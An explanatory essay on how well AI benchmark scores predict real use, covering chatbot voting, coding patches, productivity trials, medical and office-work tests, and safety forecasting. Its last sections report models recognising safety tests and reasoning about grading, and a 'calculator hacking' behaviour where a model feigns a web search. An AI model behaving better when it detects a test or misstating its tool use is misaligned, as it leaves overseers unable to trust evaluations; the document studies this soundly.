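Real users' votes also depend on the style of the replies and on who is voting. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and voters choose the longer of two replies 60% of the time. If model A writes the longer reply in 80% of comparisons, it wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56% of the votes. That is a lead of about 42 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. Headings, lists and a friendly tone could have the same effect.

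Analysts can estimate the effect of reply length from the votes and subtract it. But treating all extra length as bias would also penalise replies that are longer because they contain something the reader needs.

The mix of voters can reverse a ranking even when neither model changes. If programmers choose model A over model B 65% of the time and other users choose it 40% of the time, A wins 57.5% of the votes when 70% of voters are programmers, but 47.5% when 30% are. A company can avoid this problem by asking its own users to compare models on their own tasks, but Chatbot Arena's operators cannot because they serve many kinds of user.

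People also vote before they know whether a reply works. One of the Meta study's example prompts asks how to make minestrone soup. A rater can see which recipe is clearer and more appetising, but would have to cook both to learn which soup is better.

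## Do coding scores predict useful software work?

Programmers keep records of what happens to each piece of code, and these records show that coding scores overstate how much of a model's work is ready to use. It is less clear whether a higher-scoring model helps programmers more than a lower-scoring one. A small experiment found that it does, while a much larger study of everyday work found no clear difference.

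### Would a project accept the patches?

A patch counts as correct on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the project's tests. In a real project, it also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to merge into the code. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026).

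METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, except that they could not run the tests themselves and METR asked them not to demand new ones.

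The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The projects had already merged all of these, so the rejections suggest that maintainers disagree with one another or that standards have changed. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready.

To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The published gaps imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of items and wrote an acceptable patch for about 23%, a gap of 35 points. The adjustment raises 23% to 34% and narrows the gap to 24 points (standard error 2.7).

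The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 patches, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches and judged them more kindly, which would make the adjusted gap too large. Even a 16-point gap would mean that the coding scores seriously overstate how much useful work the models do.

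Tests can also reject good patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 items, and found a valid patch for only one item. With so few items, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so this result does not contradict OpenAI's audit, which found over-strict tests.

### Reasons for rejection

Some of the rejected patches contained bugs or did not fix the problem, and others broke another part of the project. Many worked but were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

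Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more items than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. They accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many of Opus 4's failures were now only matters of style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

METR does not see the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, such as not following a project's standards. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

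### A misleading level or a failed ranking?

The 24-point gap concerns the level of the scores, not the order of the models. METR's evidence on the order is much thinner, and the best of it comes from an estimate of each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model has an even chance of success:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
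| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both standards, but the three models in the middle appear in the opposite order. One likely reason is that GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models. However, the time horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, and five models are too few to establish that the two standards generally rank models differently. Still, the table suggests that models with similar test results can differ in how much of their work a maintainer would accept.

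METR also found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR therefore considers the evidence for a slower trend weak.

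### Trials with and without AI

Even when a patch written with AI is accepted, the programmer may have spent more time on it than they would have without AI. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, METR tested whether AI saved time. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Because of this random assignment, a difference in average time beyond sampling error must come from the AI tools.

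Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). At that time, the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided, so fairly high scores coincided with slower work. The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and to people who knew their projects very well. Other programmers had benefited even from older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised experiments in companies and found that autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10.3).

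METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give the results for two groups:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

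This kind of selection can hide much of a real effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. The total falls from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the measured saving is only 7%. Assigning the remaining tasks fairly at random doesn't correct this, because most of the tasks that AI speeds up are missing.

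The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had most reason to withhold those tasks, so the result fits the explanation that withheld tasks lowered the measured speed-up.

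### A company that doubled its pull requests

Other researchers have studied output in ordinary work, where nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

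Much of this rise may have had causes other than each developer's own use of AI. To separate the effect of AI use from those other causes, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group being studied. If output rises by 50% among developers who start using AI and by 10% among their colleagues, the 10% rise common to both groups is not counted as an effect of starting to use AI.

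In their main analysis, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. This is a causal effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so a developer might have started using AI just when a busy period began. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

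The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the total number of pull requests was growing, so a constant share still means more reversals, and faults that nobody has noticed don't lead to reversals. People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review covered about 84% of pull requests by the end.

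The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though the target could have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers also wrote more new features and bug fixes. None of this measures what the extra code was worth to customers. Epoch AI adds that extra output overstates the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently.

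### Code, releases and users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further towards the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, or agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

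People often adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so the extra work could look like an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues checked for this bias with two non-AI products. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on activity, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise. The effects of AI agents were much larger, so this bias probably explains only a small part of them.

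The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and publishing a finished version, or release. A commit is a set of code changes that a developer saves together:

| Outcome | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted by the formula below | All three kinds of tool together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +228% | starting value | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
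| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work needed at each stage. Someone has to turn lines of code into a sensible change, and someone has to decide that the program is ready. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

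(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which the formula converts to a factor of 1.54 for files, or +54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and so on down the table. However large A becomes, the formula's result can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

The formula fits the autocomplete figures well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its weight (0.75) and exponent to fit those same figures. Agents did better than the formula predicts at several stages, presumably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

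The contrast between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases should also be read with some care. The 180% is the sum of separate estimates for the three kinds of tool, and each estimate averages individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. For agents that work alongside a developer, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. The release figures include only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. They were probably more active than average, which may explain part of the drop from 180% to 30%. A release can also contain more work than before, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

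Other evidence supports the idea that human review limits output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that only part of the gains in coding carried through to final output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Some organisations are coping by reviewing less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of the rate in early 2024, before agents were in use.

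New code must also fit into an existing system and remain easy to change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. On maintenance, they cite one study that found the extra code increased the burden on experienced developers, and a controlled experiment that found code written with AI was no harder for other people to develop further.

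Finally, a release is useful only if someone wants it. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. These trends have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much AI contributed.

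### Do higher-scoring models help developers more?

Most of these studies compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show whether a higher benchmark score makes a model more useful. Two offer conflicting hints. Demirer and colleagues found that people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch saw their gains rise sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. A study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, but by the last one only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

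METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on this question. METR assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a better model can help people more, but the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and that task had a clear numerical goal, like a benchmark item.

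*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied developers' everyday work during a 19-day suspension of Fable 5. A US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. This created a natural experiment, because developers lost access regardless of their own choices. Most of their labelled work during the suspension used Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

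Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The second comparison is weaker evidence about cause because the developers chose when to switch.

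The merge rate in this study had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who would use it were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. If the model got one in ten of the rest merged, the rate would rise by only 0.7 points, too little for the comparison to detect. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who had opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied with the work, whereas METR's maintainers were judging other people's patches. Fable 5 could easily improve code or save time without a detectable change in the merge rate.

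Hua also found that, after an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check hardly changed (+0.3 points, interval −1.4 to +2.0). These results make a very large gain from a typical upgrade unlikely, but the study's title is too strong, because a 10% gain in weekly output remains possible and would be valuable.

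A simple comparison of the models in Hua's data could also rank them wrongly. On seven days in July and August, projects merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. Among pull requests from the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of Opus 4.8's apparent lead came from differences in which developers used each model and on which projects.

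Studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures related to developer productivity in the research on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically used five. The difficulty of the work probably matters too. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do, while METR's pilot used a demanding task on which a better model could keep finding improvements. If this explanation is right, people with hard problems benefit more from a model with a higher coding score than people with routine ones, and a single average gain would poorly predict the benefit to either group.

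## Do scores in medicine, office work and safety testing predict what happens in use?

Outside programming, there is much less evidence on whether scores predict results in use. Evaluators who test models on medical and office work have mostly made their tests more realistic, without checking the scores against outcomes at work. In safety research, however, OpenAI has forecast how often new models would misbehave in real conversations and then counted how often they did. When the frequency of a problem changed a lot, the forecasts usually got the direction of the change right, but one was wrong by a factor of 21.

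### From an exam question to a patient

A medical exam question contains the facts a model needs to answer it. When a patient asks a chatbot about a headache, information can get lost when the patient has to decide which facts to mention, when the chatbot has to ask about the rest, and when the patient has to understand and follow the advice.

In an invented example, model A names the right condition 95% of the time when given all the symptoms and 40% of the time when the most important one is missing. If 60% of patients mention that symptom, model A is right for 73% of all patients. If 80% of patients follow correct advice, only 58% of all patients do the right thing. Model B is right 92% of the time when given all the symptoms and also 40% of the time when the most important one is missing, but its better questions lead 90% of patients to mention that symptom. It is therefore right for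 87% of patients, and 69% do the right thing. An exam that supplies all the symptoms would rank model A first and greatly overstate how much either model helps.

Medical tests now cover more of these steps. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional work, traces the change from licensing-exam questions to 5,000 conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, simulated clinical encounters, and 300 tasks in an electronic health record. A program that plays a patient can reveal whether a model asks about a missing symptom. But it may describe symptoms more clearly than a sick person would, and it doesn't have to follow a treatment. Researchers would have to compare it with real patients before relying on scores from tests that use it.

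### Doctors who follow a wrong answer

Doctors don't always catch a model's mistakes, even though they can check its answers against their own knowledge. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each completed 16 rounds with a model that cited source passages for its answers, which gave 736 paired decisions. The invitation did not tell them that some answers or citations were wrong. The researchers drew the questions from a pool on which the model alone was right 86.4% of the time.

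As the title suggests, the model made the physicians more accurate on average but also led some of them to rely on it when it was wrong. An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time. When the model is right, the doctor corrects 80% of the answers that would have been wrong. When the model is wrong, the doctor gives up half of the answers that would have been right. Only the model's accuracy in this table comes from the study:

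| Model's answer | Share of cases | Doctor alone | Doctor with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 86.4% | 70% | 94% |
| Wrong | 13.6% | 70% | 35% |
| All cases | 100% | 70% | 86% |

The doctor's overall accuracy rises by 16 points, but it halves in the cases where the model is wrong. A second model might be right 90% of the time but make mistakes so convincing that the doctor always accepts them. The doctor's accuracy with this model would be 0.90 × 0.94, or 85%. That is slightly lower than with the first model, so testing the models alone would rank the less useful one higher.

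The average benefit in a study like this also depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include. That average applies to ordinary use only if the share of wrong answers matches the model's real error rate. The study measured the accuracy of decisions, not the health of patients.

### Why one test of office work gives 71% and another 2.5%

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of professional work. The test covers 44 occupations, which are the mostly digital ones with the largest total wages in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts compare the model's work with the professional's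 without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animated advertisements, product designs and floor plans. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. A model succeeds on a project if evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

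GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning effort (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The top scores in February 2026 were 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval and about 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index.

The choice of tasks is probably the main cause of this gap. Both tests measure whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's, and the difference in reasoning effort is unlikely to explain much. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming, so it contains many visual and audio projects. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the models' work, missing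 parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

The early harnesses made the Remote Labor Index harder still. Brand and Burnham report that models originally had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results from a much better setup, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's score equals 38 of the 240 projects, compared with 10 for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may come from the new setup. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two models had $50, because at its higher prices $50 would have run out before it finished many projects.

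### Judges who disagree, and judges who agree too easily

GDPval's experts agree with one another 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. This disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose a model's work is really better than the professional's in 10% of tasks, and experts pick the wrong one 20% of the time. The model's score is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 26%. The same errors would lower a true rate of 90% to 74%.

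In the original Remote Labor Index study, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on the few successes, which determine the score.

The Center for AI Safety also tested an AI agent as the judge. The team adjusted its strictness until its overall success rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. The agent then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It was much better at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A careless judge could miss the problem with one of GPT-5.5's projects. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed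 to show its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model was crude and unfinished.

### A test built from experts' past projects

Having a program check the work avoids most of these judging problems, but it restricts which tasks a test can include. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, takes this approach. More than 250 experts contributed to its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields. Many of the tasks come from projects that took the experts days or weeks, and 323 tasks were still awaiting a final check. The organisers would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", because no program can check whether the result is good. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

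This makes scoring more objective but removes much of the judgement from the work. A designer's client usually wants a good new game rather than an exact copy of an old one.

Agents completed about one in four tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026). On average, they fully completed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks. The best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed less than half of the easiest group and less than 10% of the hardest. It had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

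Sun and colleagues would need evidence from actual workplaces to support their suggestion that an agent that passes their test is ready for sustained work in the profession. A model can complete a past project with all its files in one folder and still fail at a job that requires it to find out what the client wants.

### From a test score to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues used GDPval scores to estimate how much time a model could save. In their simplest realistic case, a professional asks the model to do a task, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

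M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need without AI. The researchers used each model's GDPval score as w:

| Model | GDPval score | Speed-up if nobody checks the work | Speed-up with one attempt and a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
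| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

When the time a professional spends checking the output is counted, GPT-5's speed-up falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, and GPT-4o would make the professional slower. The published figures imply that running the model and checking its work takes about 28% as long as doing the task without AI, so the model saves time only if its work is good enough on more than 28% of tasks. A score of 74% would give a speed-up of about 1.8 times if checking took the same time.

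The result depends heavily on what counts as good enough. When experts looked again at GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, they preferred the model's work after all, so in roughly half they must have judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If a company would use everything except the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5's work would be good enough 82% of the time instead of 39%, and the speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

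However, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which corresponds to nearly 2% of all GPT-5's work. Such failures include insulting a customer and giving a wrong diagnosis. The calculation leaves out the cost of these mistakes and assumes that the person checking always notices them, but the physicians in the skin study did not always notice mistakes.

### Do these scores predict income or quality at work?

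Unlike the trials with software developers, the estimates above do not measure people at work. Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful, mostly to people who delegate separate tasks to AI, but they don't test this.

The Remote Labor Index also reports "dollars earned", the total that the original clients paid for the projects a model completed successfully. No client paid the models. In 2025 the leading agent, Manus, "earned" $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. It completed 2.5% of the projects, but its share of the money was smaller because it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones.

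Real clients can also change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. A fixed set of old projects can't capture these changes. To show that the scores predict income or quality, researchers would have to give new paid work to models with different scores and compare the results.

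The link between a task's length and its difficulty for models also differs between the tests. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate did not fall as projects got longer. A model can finish hours' worth of coding in minutes, for example, but may fail at transcribing music that a professional could do quickly. Managers therefore can't safely judge from a task's length whether a model can do it.

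### When a model recognises a safety test

A model may behave better in a safety test when it detects that it is being tested, a problem mostly absent from tests of office work. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, a model can learn to behave well in those situations and less well elsewhere.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11% of all tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.96% of all real conversations, nearly nine times the rate in tests.

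Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how different tests look from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also searched its original reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone was overseeing or grading its work:

| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Metagaming in the original reasoning |
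| --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The first column of percentages shows how often GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, which doesn't mean it noticed them while working. Its original reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 could easily recognise mathematics problems as tests but rarely thought about grading while solving them. It often had such thoughts during the tests for scheming and cheating, so those results are the least certain to carry over to ordinary use.

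### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

The replayed conversations in the table come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
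4. Use another model to count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour, and treat that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, count the same misbehaviour in real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test, which covers only forbidden content and uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7.

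The simulation compared less well with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

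Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so repeating the old rates could also produce a high correlation.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation, the rate still differed from the rate in real use, so changes in what users were asking could not be the main cause. They estimate that without the environmental differences, the largest error in any category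 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate these systems' responses, using the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. To check realism, a separate model tried to identify the real work in pairs of real and simulated work. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulations look realistic, but not that they accurately forecast an agent's misbehaviour.

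Simulations are still likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Tests that deliberately provoke such failures are still necessary, even though models often identify them as tests.

### Users, context and incentives

A user who reacts to the model is hard to include in any of these tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include no conversation with a client. OpenAI's simulation uses real people's messages, but those people were replying to an older model, and the simulation stops after one new reply. The study of physicians did include users, and it found a problem that measuring the model's accuracy alone could not reveal.

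Test results can be misleading when the context differs from that of real use. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out where to find information and what the result should look like. Employees often have to do the same, so the full GDPval score probably overstates how well a model would handle a typical work request. In OpenAI's simulation, an inaccurate environment made calculator hacking look much rarer than it was.

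People who judge work in a test also have less at stake than people who use it. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes deciding whether a reasonable client would accept a project. A client who has to build from a floor plan has more reason to look for mistakes, and a doctor has more reason to question an answer when a real patient could be harmed.

In safety testing, the developer has the best evidence but also an interest in releasing the model. Outside researchers generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases. Their forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They propose that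 developers publish their forecasts alongside the actual rates. This would make it easier to hold a developer to a forecast, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer's count of misbehavior after release.
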